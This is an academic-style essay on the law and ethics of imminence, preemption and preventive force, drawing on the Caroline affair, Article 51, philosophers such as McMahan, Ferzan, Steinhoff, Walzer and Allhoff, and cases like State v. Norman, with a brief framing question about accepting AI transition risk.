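# Imminence, preemption and preventive action against threats that are not yet present

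## The Caroline standard and the difference between preemption and prevention

Criminal law and the law of war both allow force in self-defence, but usually only against an attack that is under way or imminent, meaning about to begin. Someone who learns that a neighbour means to kill him next month may go to the police or move house, but he may not shoot the neighbour today. A state that expects an invasion in five years is in roughly the same position, although it has much less access to anything like a police force.

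The limit looks sensible in most cases but hard to justify in a few, mainly those where waiting would leave the victim no chance of defence. Lawyers arguing about such cases between states usually start from a formula that an American politician wrote after a border raid in 1837.

### The Caroline affair

In 1837 a rebellion broke out against British rule in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Caroline Affair*, the rebellion failed and its leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, retreated with some 200 followers to Navy Island in the Niagara River. Most of the men who gathered there were American sympathisers. The Caroline, a small, privately owned American steamer, brought them weapons and recruits. On the night of 29 December a British-Canadian party crossed the river to Schlosser, in New York State, where the boat was moored, set it on fire and sent it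 towards Niagara Falls. Most accounts say it went over the falls, but according to The Canadian Encyclopedia it capsized and sank first. One American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid. Reports of further deaths circulated for years, but nobody has confirmed them.

The United States demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that self-defence had made the raid necessary. The dispute then largely stalled until November 1840, when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, for his alleged part in the raid. The British government insisted that the raid was an official act for which no individual could stand trial. A jury eventually acquitted McLeod, but for a time war was a real possibility. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) reports that one American general put the odds of war at 50 per cent, but adds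 that this figure may be too high.

During this quarrel, in April 1841, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, sent Fox the passage that lawyers still quote. He wrote that Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defense" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He repeated the passage in July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle the dispute.

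*Docking the Caroline* (Green 2006) reprints the rest of the letter at length, and it shows what Webster meant. "Instant" concerns timing, so Britain had to show that its men could not have waited for daylight. "No choice of means" concerns alternatives, so Britain also had to show that warning the people on board would have been impossible or useless, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough. "No moment for deliberation" joins the two, since a government with time to think usually has time to protest or negotiate. "Overwhelming" is the vaguest of the four, and seems to concern how grave and pressing the danger is. Webster added that even a real necessity would allow nothing "unreasonable or excessive", because the act had to stay within the necessity that justified it. He did not believe that burning a boat at night, with unarmed men asleep on board, could meet this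 test.

Ashburton answered the next day, accepting the principles and using Webster's own wording. He maintained that the facts of the raid met that standard as well as those of any similar case in history, which Webster continued to dispute.

Only part of the Caroline formula is about time, which helps explain why the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) can treat it as a test of necessity and call imminence the wrong lens. For most lawyers, though, "Caroline" now stands for the rule that a state may strike first only against an imminent attack.

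This is odd, because the raid was hardly a first strike. Waxman summarizes what the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese found in the archives while researching a book on the affair. Navy Island was British territory, so the men occupying it had already invaded. They had shelled the Canadian mainland and boats on the river, and more men and weapons were arriving. Forcese therefore sees the raid as an effort to weaken "a weeks-old attack", and Waxman admits that he described it wrongly in earlier work. These facts were known at the time. In *The Merits of the Case*, Forcese quotes the English jurist Robert Phillimore, who wrote in 1842 of rebels firing "day and night" on the British frontier.

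Green had also written in 2006 that the rebels had not yet attacked. In his later *Book Review* of Forcese, he finds that reading less credible than he used to, but still arguable, because the boat was docked for the night and one could say that one attack was over and the next had not begun. He also thinks that if governments have since adopted Webster's formula as a test for striking first, it may not matter much that Webster was writing about something else.

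The raid violated the territory of the United States, which was at peace with Britain, to stop private persons whom the American government did not control. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, concluded in 1980 and again in 2001 that the case involved a plea of necessity rather than self-defence. In 1980 it reasoned that Webster had not made Britain's excuse depend on any wrong by the United States. If the Commission is right, the case that gave lawyers their test for using force against an attacker was partly about harm to a state that had not attacked.

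### From Nuremberg to Article 51

The formula came from an exchange of letters between two diplomats, which did not make law for other states, and for a long time governments paid it little attention. Green doubts that it described the law even in 1837, when states claimed a much looser right of "self-preservation". Britain had bombarded Copenhagen on similar grounds in 1807, fearing that Napoleon would attack from Denmark. The legal journal JUSTICE (2026) notes that Britain restated Webster's idea in an 1893 arbitration over fur seals. But in 1923, after an Italian was killed, Italy bombed and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in response, and the diplomats handling the dispute for the League of Nations found the occupation lawful.

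The formula gained much of its standing in 1946, at the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis. The defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. According to the United Nations historical review of aggression, the tribunal replied with Webster's words. It found that the German planners had not been trying to forestall "an imminent Allied landing", and that at most their plans might have prevented an Allied occupation "at some future date". The tribunal also rejected the argument that Germany alone could judge whether it needed to act, reasoning that somebody must be able to investigate and rule on a claim of self-defence "if international law is ever to be enforced".

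The United Nations Charter of 1945 generally prohibits states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves their "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether this allows any force before an attack.

On the strict reading, a state has no right of self-defence until somebody attacks it. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, names Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin among those who held this view. According to Deeks, its supporters argue that the text is plain and that a clear line is harder to abuse than a vague one. They also argue that governments should take a growing threat to the Security Council instead of dealing with it alone, and warn that if each of two hostile states may strike first, each has a reason to strike before the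 other does.

Defenders of the broader reading rely on the word "inherent". They argue that the Charter preserves the right states already had, which covered imminent attacks. In a 1958 passage that JUSTICE quotes, the English lawyer Derek Bowett added that no government can be expected to wait for the first blow, because with modern weapons that blow may destroy a state's ability to resist.

The strict reading fits the words better, but its supporters have trouble holding to it. Even Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes use force against an apparently offensive operation that has not yet become an attack. The broad reading is hard to limit. If "inherent" includes whatever rights states claimed before 1945, then Copenhagen and Corfu suggest a much wider right than Webster's, and those who want to restrict it to imminent attacks need some further reason.

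Lubell (2014) reports in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* that the International Court of Justice has twice declined to rule on whether a state may use force in self-defence before an attack occurs. In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General concluded that it may, provided that the attack is imminent, "no other means would deflect it" and the response is proportionate. Deeks judged in 2015 that the strict reading, which rules this out, had become a minority view. Lubell, a year earlier, was less sure that either side had a majority. The law is much clearer on force against threats that are not imminent. Deeks describes the defenders of such force as a minority too, and the only clearly lawful route she finds for it is authorisation by the Security Council.

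### Defence, preemption and prevention

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes three uses of force. Defence repels an attack in progress, preemptive force is used against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, and preventive force is used against a threat that is expected but not imminent. The idea of prevention extends beyond war to any harmful or risky measure that people take against a threat they expect later, such as locking up a dangerous person before he commits a crime.

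Two Israeli strikes illustrate the difference. In 1967, after Egypt had massed its forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, Israel attacked the Egyptian air force. Many scholars treat the attack as a model of preemption, and Deeks notes that it drew little criticism at the United Nations. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was not yet running. This strike was preventive, and governments condemned it. Britain objected, in nearly Webster's words, that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity".

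Writers use these terms inconsistently. The Nuremberg tribunal wrote "preventive" where McMahan would write "preemptive". Deeks uses "anticipatory" for the imminent case and keeps "pre-emptive" for attacks that are likely and fairly near but not yet about to happen. Governments can benefit from the confusion. In its National Security Strategy of 2002, the year before it invaded Iraq, the United States government said that it would act "preemptively", even when it could not tell when or where an enemy would attack. McMahan objects that the government was claiming a right to prevention under the more respectable name of preemption.

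He also points out that all defence is preventive in one sense, since nobody can ward off a harm that has already happened. So anyone who thinks preemption is permissible but prevention is not has to explain why it matters how close the attack is. It helps to start with what makes defensive harm permissible in ordinary cases.

### What makes defensive harm permissible

Suppose Ben, with no excuse, comes at Ana with a knife, and Ana has a gun. If she can step inside and lock the door, she may not shoot, because a less harmful option would avert the threat well enough. This requirement is called necessity. Lubell stresses that it is distinct from imminence, because an attack may be moments away when some peaceful means would still stop it.

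If there is no door and Ben only means to knock off Ana's hat, shooting him might be the only way to save the hat, but it would fail the condition of proportionality because it would do far more harm than it averted. If Ben has the knife again and Ana has no door to hide behind, she may shoot him.

Since Ana cannot be sure what Ben will manage to do, she has to weigh the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance that Ben kills one person amounts to 0.1 expected deaths, while the same chance that he kills a hundred people by blowing up a building amounts to ten, and could justify a much stronger response.

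Liability, rather than necessity or proportionality, explains why Ben is the one who may be made to bear the harm. By attacking Ana, he has lost his right not to be harmed for the purpose of stopping that attack, so she does not wrong him if she shoots him in these circumstances. She still may not shoot him a week later out of anger. Nor would cheating on his taxes have made him liable to defensive killing, because the wrong has to be connected to the threat.

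In another version of the story, Ben has no knife and no bad intentions, but he is unknowingly carrying a deadly infection and is about to walk into a crowded town. Ana locks him in a barn for a month. He has done nothing to lose his rights, so she wrongs him, yet she may be justified because the harm she averts is so much greater than the harm she does. This is a lesser-evil justification. In McMahan's account, an attacker's own conduct weakens or removes the constraint against harming him, but in a case like Ben's the constraint remains and is outweighed. The benefit therefore has to be much greater than it would for harming an attacker, and McMahan thinks we would owe the person compensation that we would not owe an attacker.

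### Three ways for a threat to be "not yet present"

When people object that a threat is "not yet present", they may mean that the harm is distant in time, that it is uncertain, or that nobody has yet done anything wrong. These objections are easy to confuse because all three are often true at once, but each can be true without the others.

In McMahan's Paralysis Case, an attack is days away but very likely. You have an illness that will leave you temporarily paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you then, and you find his detailed plans in his diary. The police believe him when he says that you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. Your enemy has already begun to carry out his plan, and after a certain point you will no longer be able to avert the threat. McMahan thinks that you may kill him first if there really is no other way to survive.

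In a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a peril might count as "imminent" however far off it was, so long as it was certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying this reasoning to war. The court was dealing with an environmental danger that scientists could assess, and nobody can judge another government's future intentions in that way.

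A more familiar case is an attack that is happening now but may never cause harm. A man already swinging a club at you is plainly doing wrong, but he may be inept or repent halfway. McMahan even allows that the sudden agony of a kidney stone might stop him.

McMahan's Future Killer Case describes a threat without wrongdoing. A five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes, and more than 99 per cent of people who have it become serial killers, even after the best treatment. He torments animals and bullies other children but has committed no crime. The evidence that he poses a threat is better than the evidence most victims of an actual attack have. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to lock the boy away, as one might quarantine a carrier of disease, but it would still be unjust to him. A threat can also involve no wrongdoing when the harm is imminent. A careful driver whose brakes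 fail without warning may be seconds from killing a pedestrian, though he has done nothing wrong.

Each kind of absence counts against force for a different reason. Distance in time mostly weakens the case for necessity, because it leaves room for other remedies. Uncertainty lowers the expected harm, which makes it harder for a response to be proportionate. The absence of wrongdoing counts against liability, and better forecasting cannot make up for it, as the boy's case shows. Imminence is a convenient test partly because someone who is about to strike has usually left his victim no time, made his intentions clear and started to do wrong.

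A pandemic that has not broken out is absent in all of these ways. It is part of the background risk, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than AI. Superintelligent AI might one day end that risk, but launching it would carry a transition risk, a one-off chance that the launch itself causes a catastrophe. Can defensive reasoning justify accepting the transition risk now to forestall pandemics or wars that do not yet exist?

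## The view that a wrongful threat must already be under way

People usually defend the imminence requirement by saying that it prevents unnecessary force. This is a good reason to have the requirement, but a poor reason to apply it when waiting would be fatal, as in McMahan's Paralysis Case, where it would forbid a necessary killing.

Anyone who wants to keep the imminence requirement even there has to show that it serves a purpose that necessity does not. The most ambitious attempt starts from the idea that self-defence is a response to what another person is doing, so needing to kill someone to survive is not enough.

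### Defence as a response to aggression

In 1884 an English court ruled on the case of Dudley and Stephens, two sailors who had killed and eaten the cabin boy, Richard Parker, after about twenty days in a lifeboat with almost no food. They said they would have starved otherwise. Even if that was true, they did not act in self-defence, because Parker, who was close to death himself, threatened nobody. If he had lunged at Dudley with a knife, Dudley could have killed him in self-defence.

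The American legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan uses this pair of cases in *Defending Imminence* (2004) to argue against people who wanted to drop the imminence requirement, among them defenders of the Iraq war and lawyers for women who had killed sleeping abusers. Dudley needs to kill in both versions, so his need cannot explain why only one of them is self-defence. She points out that the law treats necessity and self-defence differently. All jurisdictions accept self-defence as a defence to murder, but many do not accept necessity. Compensation differs too, much as McMahan thinks it should. In 1910 an American court made a shipowner pay for the damage his ship had done to a dock in a storm, although he had been right to keep the ship tied up there. Someone who shoots an attacker, by contrast, owes nothing.

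Ferzan asks what would follow if people could defend themselves as soon as they needed to. In one example, B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is jealous, always carries a gun and draws faster than B. B reasonably believes that A will eventually find out, and that B will then be unable to defend himself. We have to assume that B cannot move away. If the right to self-defence begins when the defender needs to act, B may shoot A today, although A has no wish to hurt him and does not know about the affair.

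She also gives a numerical example. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that A will ever try to kill B, and B has a 70 per cent chance of saving himself if he acts now. Later, the danger will rise to 70 per cent and B's chance of saving himself will fall to 30 per cent. A rule based only on B's needs lets him act now, even though A will probably never attack. B then improves his own chances by risking A's life, though A has done nothing to bring this on himself.

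Ferzan argues that these cases lack aggression, which requires an act. Criminal law distinguishes a guilty mind from the *actus reus*, the guilty act, and usually requires both for punishment. Ferzan describes imminence as the *actus reus* of aggression. A man who draws his gun has begun his aggression, and his victim's response is defence because it responds to that aggression. A bad intention alone is not enough, since it is hard to tell a settled plan from a passing thought, and people often abandon even settled plans. Necessity still matters, but only as a limit on the right of defence, which comes from the other person's aggression.

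This is easier to see with states. If need alone justified force, India and Pakistan could each attack the other in self-defence, and nobody could say which was the aggressor. Ferzan concludes that the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was not self-defence. Saddam Hussein had attacked his neighbours and his own people, but he had not committed aggression against the United States.

An example from the legal scholar Robert Schopp challenges this view. Two hikers, X and Y, are crossing a desert, and Y has repeatedly tried to kill X. Both are almost out of water, and X has sprained his ankle. Y walks past him holding a box of rat poison and vows to poison the next water hole after filling his own canteen. No attack seems imminent, since Y still has to reach the water hole. But X will never catch up with him, so it would be strange to tell X that he has to wait before defending himself.

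Ferzan agrees that X may kill Y. Y has announced his intention, has recently tried to kill X and is able to carry out the threat, and she thinks these facts together already amount to aggression. This answer is plausible, but if Y is an aggressor before his attack is imminent, then imminence is only a rough sign of aggression, and Ferzan accepts that the requirement is sometimes too strict. She also admits that it may be hard to say how far an aggressor must have gone. Her critics say that imminence is merely a proxy for necessity, and they could fairly object that she has made it a proxy for aggression instead.

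The remaining requirement, that there be an act, still excludes a good deal. It protects A from B, and it protects the five-year-old in McMahan's Future Killer Case. It would probably let the victim in the Paralysis Case defend himself, because his enemy has announced the murder and begun to carry it out. But it rules out self-defence against a pandemic, since a virus cannot aggress against anyone, and against a war that nobody has yet taken steps to start.

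Ferzan does not forbid all harm done to prevent a disaster. She considers the argument that some harm now will mean less harm overall, for instance if a strike on a nuclear programme averts a nuclear war. She replies that anyone who argues this way is trying to override people's rights, not defend themselves, and should have to meet a very high standard. This is a lesser-evil justification, and the less demanding standard for someone under attack should not apply to it.

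### Easier terms for the person under attack

*Self-Defense and Imminence*, by the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff (2015), is mainly about how much looser the rules are for self-defence than for other uses of force. Steinhoff borrows a distinction from German law, which has one justification for self-defence and another, "justifying emergency", for dealing with other dangers. On his view, you may sometimes use force against a person who is only planning an attack, but only under the stricter rules of the emergency justification.

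Steinhoff requires the attack to be imminent, but not the harm. If someone is about to fire a painless ray at you that will kill you in ten years, you may defend yourself now under the ordinary rules of self-defense. On his view, a threat can therefore be present years before it harms anyone.

Steinhoff thinks necessity requires a defender to choose the mildest of the means that are equally safe and effective, without running any extra risk for the attacker's sake. People often take necessity to require the mildest means that would work, which he thinks is much too kind to attackers. Suppose you are practically certain to survive an attack if you shoot, but have only a 99 per cent chance if you use a taser. If the law made everyone use the taser, one victim in a hundred would die to spare the attackers. Steinhoff notes that most people would let an innocent person kill a hundred culpable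 attackers if that were the only way to save his life. He asks why the same person may not kill one attacker to avoid a one-in-a-hundred risk of dying.

These permissive rules apply only once an attack is imminent or under way. Carl comes towards you shouting that you are going to die, and points a gun at you from seven steps away. Dave plans to murder you in two weeks and has bought a gun to do it, but is now asleep in bed. Shooting either man would almost certainly stop him. Tasering Carl, or locking Dave up until the authorities arrive, would have a 90 per cent chance of working. Steinhoff thinks you may shoot Carl rather than use the taser, but must accept some extra risk to avoid shooting Dave, though perhaps not as much as 10 per cent.

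Steinhoff also thinks that Carl may not shoot back when you defend yourself, but that Dave, if he wakes up and finds you standing over him with a gun, may take his own gun from under the pillow and fight. So someone who uses force early may be justified and still face justified resistance. Steinhoff disagrees here with the standard German commentaries, which do not accept that both sides could be in the right.

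The main reason for having two sets of rules is the risk of mistakes. People abandon plans much more often than attacks they have already begun, and a plan usually leaves time for somebody to talk the planner out of it or arrest him. If everyone who believed he had discovered a plot could kill on Carl's terms, many of the people killed would never have attacked, and some would not have been plotting at all. Steinhoff thinks the requirement exists largely to protect innocent people whom others mistake for attackers. This answers the complaint that the requirement sacrifices victims to protect murderers. A person with a gun pointed at him cannot be expected to make fine moral calculations, so the law gives him a simpler rule.

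The obvious difficulty is that all this is only usually true. The evidence against Dave might be as good as the evidence against Carl, and tonight might be the only chance to stop him. Steinhoff replies that nobody in real life has reliable probabilities of this kind, and that a rule can be right for a whole class of cases even if it fits a few badly. He adds that Dave's victim is not helpless, because in extreme circumstances the emergency justification will permit the same force as self-defence would have.

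The second part of this reply is stronger, because it means that the Paralysis Case does not refute the imminence requirement: the victim can have a justification other than self-defence. The first part makes the whole distinction depend on how badly we predict each other's behaviour. As the evidence about Dave improves, it becomes harder to see why you should take extra risks for him, or why he should be free to shoot you when he could end the danger by giving up his plan. Steinhoff partly accepts this, since he says that what we can expect of Dave depends on what Dave knows about how likely he is to carry out the plan.

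The emergency justification can also cover harm to people who pose no threat, so it is the part of Steinhoff's scheme that could apply to a drastic measure against a future pandemic. Whoever took the measure would have to consider milder alternatives, including somewhat less reliable ones. And if even Dave may resist, then presumably so may the innocent people the measure endangers.

### When institutions cannot act in time

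In an ordinary country the police would deal with Dave, and Onder Bakircioglu bases his defence of imminence on that fact in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law* (2009). Citizens have given up the private use of force to the state, partly because people are bad judges in their own disputes. Locke thought self-love would make them partial and passion would carry them too far. Citizens recover the right to use force when a threat is imminent, because the aggressor then, in Locke's words, "allows not time to appeal to our common judge".

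Bakircioglu's argument differs from Ferzan's on prevention, which Bakircioglu does not oppose in itself. He thinks the police may act against a threat that is not yet imminent, and so may the Security Council, which holds the corresponding authority among states. He objects to a private person or a single government doing so on its own judgement.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson gives a hard case. Soon after leaving port, the crew of a ship find a slow leak that will sink it within two days. The captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. If the crew mutiny now, they can reach the shore, but by the time the danger is imminent, they will be too far out to have much hope.

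Bakircioglu's first answer is that the crew should tell the police, who are free to step in early. His second is that if no help is available, the captain's refusal already puts them in immediate danger, and they may use proportionate force to take over the ship. The first answer is sensible where it applies. The second seems to abandon the imminence requirement, because the ship will float for another two days. If a danger becomes "immediate" once nobody will help and the chance to act will soon be gone, the word means much the same as "necessary". Ferzan had already complained that George Fletcher, the legal theorist on whom Bakircioglu relies, was only saying that people may act when it is "really, really necessary".

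In a later article, *Self-Defense and the State* (2008), Ferzan asks what should happen when the state fails to protect a citizen. If imminence only divides power between citizens and the state, a citizen whom the police have let down should get some of that power back. She tests this on the case of Bernhard Goetz, who had been mugged before and shot four youths on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. Even if the state had failed him, it still seems to matter whether he believed that these four were about to rob or kill him, and past failures by the police do not settle that. She concludes that the right to self-defence has limits that would exist even without a state.

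Institutions fail much more often between states. Bakircioglu concedes that vetoes have often deadlocked the Security Council, and that it has no army of its own and cannot act against a great power such as the United States. But he does not conclude that states therefore recover much of their freedom to protect themselves. He cites the same 2004 United Nations panel that accepted force against imminent attacks. The panel reasoned that if a threat is not imminent and the Council refuses to authorise force, there will by definition be time to try negotiation, deterrence and containment. It also warned that to allow one state to act alone "is to allow all".

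The warning about precedent is serious. The point about time proves less than the panel needs, since there can be plenty of time before an attack and still no peaceful measure that will work. But the political argument, unlike the others, explains why the same preventive measure may be acceptable from a court or the Security Council and unacceptable from whoever is most frightened.

### Threats that are present but not near

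In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) agrees that a threat has to be present but does not think the attack has to be near. He finds Webster's formula too strict and draws the line "at the point of sufficient threat". He holds that a state may strike first if its enemy has a manifest intent to injure it and has prepared actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and if waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly magnify the risk.

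Under this test, the attack may be weeks away, and the enemy may not have fixed a date or even finally decided to attack. But the intent, the preparations and the situation that makes waiting dangerous must all exist now. Like Ferzan, Walzer firmly rejects wars to preserve the balance of power, in which rulers watch a neighbour grow stronger and attack out of fear alone. He requires the target state to be "already" engaged in harming us by its threats, even if it has not yet hurt anyone physically.

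In one of Ferzan's examples, a country has weapons of mass destruction and friendly relations with the United States, but Americans suspect that its voters will soon elect a zealot with anti-Western ideas. There may be good reason to worry, and the weapons may be much easier to destroy now than later. Under Walzer's test, the United States still may not attack, because nobody in power in that country intends to harm it or is preparing to do so. For the same reason, a country may not attack another it now gets on well with because war might break out between them in twenty years.

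Walzer explains in a later essay that aggression is wrong because it forces people to fight and die for their state and the common life it protects. Crossing a border is wrong because it signifies a threat to the community. If that is right, a government that makes a threat can do some of this wrong before its soldiers move, by leaving another country no safe choice except to fight.

Walzer's chief example is the Six-Day War. In May 1967, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran and sent away the United Nations force that had stood on the border for ten years. President Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. On 30 May, Jordan agreed to put its army under Egyptian command if fighting broke out. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thought it unlikely that Egypt had meant to start the war, but he still judged the Israeli strike legitimate. Nasser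 could keep regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, but Israel had called up reservists who would soon have to go back to their jobs, so waiting would have weakened it.

According to Michael Oren's history of the 1967 war, the Egyptian commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, had planned to attack Israel on 27 May, but Nasser called the operation off after the Soviet government urged him not to strike first. There is little sign that Nasser planned another attack. By early June he expected Israel to attack and had decided to absorb the first blow. American intelligence thought his forces in the Sinai had taken up defensive positions. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian build-up did not prove Nasser had been about to attack.

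This makes the Six-Day War a much weaker example of preemption than it first seemed. If no attack was about to begin on 5 June, Israel's strike was not preemptive in McMahan's sense, although Egypt had come close enough to attacking in May to make Israel's fear reasonable. The evidence does less to undermine Walzer's verdict, because he never relied on an Egyptian plan to attack. It mainly casts doubt on whether the case met his third condition, that waiting would greatly magnify the risk. American officials expected Israel to win whoever struck first, and so did many Israeli generals, though they thought far more people would die if Israel waited. Whether waiting would have "greatly" magnified the risk depends on whether the risk in question is to soldiers' lives or to the survival of the state.

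Nasser may have been bluffing, hoping to keep the Straits closed without a war. If so, Walzer's test allowed Israel to kill thousands of people to stop an attack that was never going to come. Walzer can reply that, on his account of aggression, Nasser had already wronged the Israelis by threatening them. A man who points an unloaded gun at you has little ground for complaint if you treat it as loaded. This reply is persuasive about Nasser, but less so about the Egyptian conscripts in the Sinai, who had not chosen to bluff anyone. McMahan and the philosopher David Rodin have both asked what such soldiers do to lose their right not to be killed.

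## The view that imminence only stands in for necessity

Walzer stopped asking whether an attack was near, but he still required the threat to be present. A more radical view is that imminence matters only as evidence that force is necessary. It is good evidence because someone facing an attack in the next few seconds usually has no way out except force. When we have better evidence, on this view, we should rely on that and ignore how soon the attack will come.

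Paul Robinson, who invented the case of the leaking ship, has another that is harder to answer. A kidnapper locks up his victim and announces that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food every morning, and each visit gives the victim a chance to kill him and get away. If the victim has to wait until the murder is imminent, he must pass up these chances and hope for another when the kidnapper comes in with a knife. Robinson thinks the victim may act as early as he needs to to defend himself effectively, and it is hard to disagree.

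But the kidnapper is already attacking his victim by keeping him locked up. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many American states have borrowed from, allows deadly force against kidnapping itself. Ferzan could say that the aggression began with the abduction. The case shows that a victim may kill in self-defense before his own death is imminent, which Steinhoff accepts anyway. It doesn't settle whether a person may kill someone who has not yet attacked him.

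In McMahan's Paralysis Case, your enemy has not attacked you yet and will not for about a week. Most of the odd details rule out alternatives. The police side with your enemy because he used to practise as a psychiatrist and can make your fears sound like a symptom. He writes in his diary that the police will probably catch him, but that the prospect of prison will not deter him. We are also to assume that you cannot hire a bodyguard.

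McMahan then considers what imminence could add. An attack in progress is strong evidence that someone will suffer unjust harm unless the victim acts, and an imminent attack is slightly weaker evidence. Normally the victim doesn't need to act any earlier because the police can deal with the threat, but here the police had enough time and still failed. Your enemy may still change his mind, but so may a man who is already swinging a club. The cases differ in how likely the harm is, and in this case murder is more likely than in many ordinary attacks.

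This is a good argument that imminence matters as evidence that force is necessary. McMahan does not think such evidence is all that matters. He also asks what the target has done to become liable, and evidence of necessity does not answer that question. In the Paralysis Case, the enemy has done a great deal that bears on liability.

### State v. Norman

Real cases of this kind have mostly involved women who killed men who had beaten them for years. McMahan notes that courts have refused to accept self-defence as a justification for these killings, even while conceding that the women reasonably believed their lives would soon be at grave risk.

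The best known is State v. Norman, which the North Carolina Supreme Court decided in 1989. Allhoff (2019) sets out the facts in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*. Judy Norman's husband had beaten her for many years, burned her, doused her with hot coffee and forced her into prostitution at a truck stop. The violence grew worse, and he threatened to kill her. When the police came, she would not file a complaint for fear of what he would do afterwards. He went on beating and burning her, refused her food and made her sleep on the floor. One night, while he slept, she took their grandchild to a neighbour's house, came back with a pistol and shot him three times in the head.

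The trial judge would not let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter. To put self-defence to the jury, she needed evidence that she believed she had to kill her husband to save herself from imminent death or great bodily harm, and that a person of ordinary firmness would have believed the same in her circumstances. Norman testified that she expected the abuse to start again as soon as he woke, and an expert said that she thought her death at his hands was inevitable. The Supreme Court held that this was not a fear of imminent death, because her husband was asleep and she had had "ample time and opportunity to resort to other means".

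The court was giving two different reasons, because his being asleep bears on imminence, while whether she could have done something else bears on necessity. Allhoff argues that judges in such cases conflate the two and could have reached the same results without mentioning imminence.

Allhoff finds the same pattern in two other cases. In State v. Schroeder (Nebraska, 1978), a prisoner named Schroeder owed a violent cellmate $3,000 in gambling debts. The cellmate hinted that he would collect some of it that night, apparently by raping Schroeder. Schroeder lay awake for some hours and then stabbed the sleeping man with a table knife. In Ha v. State (Alaska, 1995), a fisherman named Ha shot a man in the back the morning after the man had threatened to kill him. The judges in both cases said that the danger was not imminent. Allhoff thinks it was enough that Schroeder could have asked the warden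 for help, although the prison had ignored his earlier request for a transfer, and that Ha could have gone to the police or fled.

Norman's case is harder, as Allhoff admits, and he is not sure that her claim should have failed. Nothing physical kept her in the house, since she had just walked to the neighbour's. But the police had already come once without ending the violence. Her lawyers also relied on evidence of "battered woman syndrome", a psychological account of how repeated cycles of violence and remorse keep women with their abusers. Some later courts have been more receptive to such evidence. In 1996 the California Supreme Court held that jurors should consider the situation from the defendant's perspective. Jurors must still decide, however, whether she reasonably believed that an attack was imminent, while the real difficulty in Norman's case was whether she would have been safe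 if she had left. A jury could have tried to answer that question, but the imminence requirement prevented it from doing so.

The Nebraska judges wanted a stricter rule because they saw "a very real danger" in legalising preventive assaults in response to nothing more than threats. Jurors may well be too quick to believe that a frightened person had no alternative. But this is a reason to demand good evidence of necessity, and the fact that a husband was asleep is poor evidence that his wife could safely have gone elsewhere.

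### Dropping the requirement

Allhoff would drop the imminence requirement altogether. He first points out that American law already separates imminence from necessity. Nearly every state lets people stand and fight in their own homes even if they could safely escape, so they may use unnecessary force against an imminent attack. He has to invent cases where force is necessary but the attack is not imminent.

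In one case, Carl is repairing the outside of a space station when Denise moves to disconnect his tether. His suit will keep him alive for two days, and he has a pistol. Allhoff thinks Carl may shoot her, even though his death is not imminent. The case is a fair criticism of statutes such as the one in Illinois, which largely limits deadly force to preventing imminent death or injury. It isn't a problem for Steinhoff's view, which requires only the attack to be imminent, because Denise is already reaching for the tether.

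Allhoff builds a better case from the Model Penal Code. Under the Code, force must be "immediately necessary" against force that the other person will use "on the present occasion". The drafters said they chose these words to avoid requiring imminence, and gave the example of an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements. In Allhoff's version, Albert is alone in a locked cell with one bullet in his pistol, and Bertha is going to fetch twenty people to attack him. Nobody is attacking him yet, and one bullet will be useless once the group arrives. He should surely be allowed to shoot Bertha before she goes.

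Even here, though, Bertha has already set about harming him. Ferzan's case of the jealous husband better tests whether necessity is enough by itself, because the person who dies has done nothing. A does not know that B is having an affair with his wife, but will kill B when he finds out. Allhoff first replies that B could move to another state or ask the police for protection. If nothing else would work, he accepts that B may kill A, because A would otherwise certainly kill B. He is at least consistent, since he also disagrees with the judges in Dudley and Stephens, who thought that a person may have a duty to sacrifice his own life.

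Few people will go as far as Allhoff does. B's need explains why he wants to kill A, but not why A should be the one to die. A more plausible version of the view also requires that the person killed be liable, so B may not kill A, however necessary it is, because A has done nothing to make himself liable. Allhoff considers counting the other person's intentions, but rejects the idea because he thinks it would concede too much to his opponents. But it would not concede that a threat must be close in time, since people can make murderous plans and start to carry them out years in advance.

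Allhoff sees a practical case for the imminence requirement, as a safeguard against people who are too ready to think that force is necessary. If force against distant threats is very rarely necessary, a blanket rule against it will seldom do harm. But he objects to applying the rule to the few people for whom waiting really would be fatal.

### Comparing the risks of each option

If imminence is evidence of necessity, it matters what necessity means. It cannot simply mean that there is no other way to survive, because there is almost always another way that might work. In an example from Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), a defender can either shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance.

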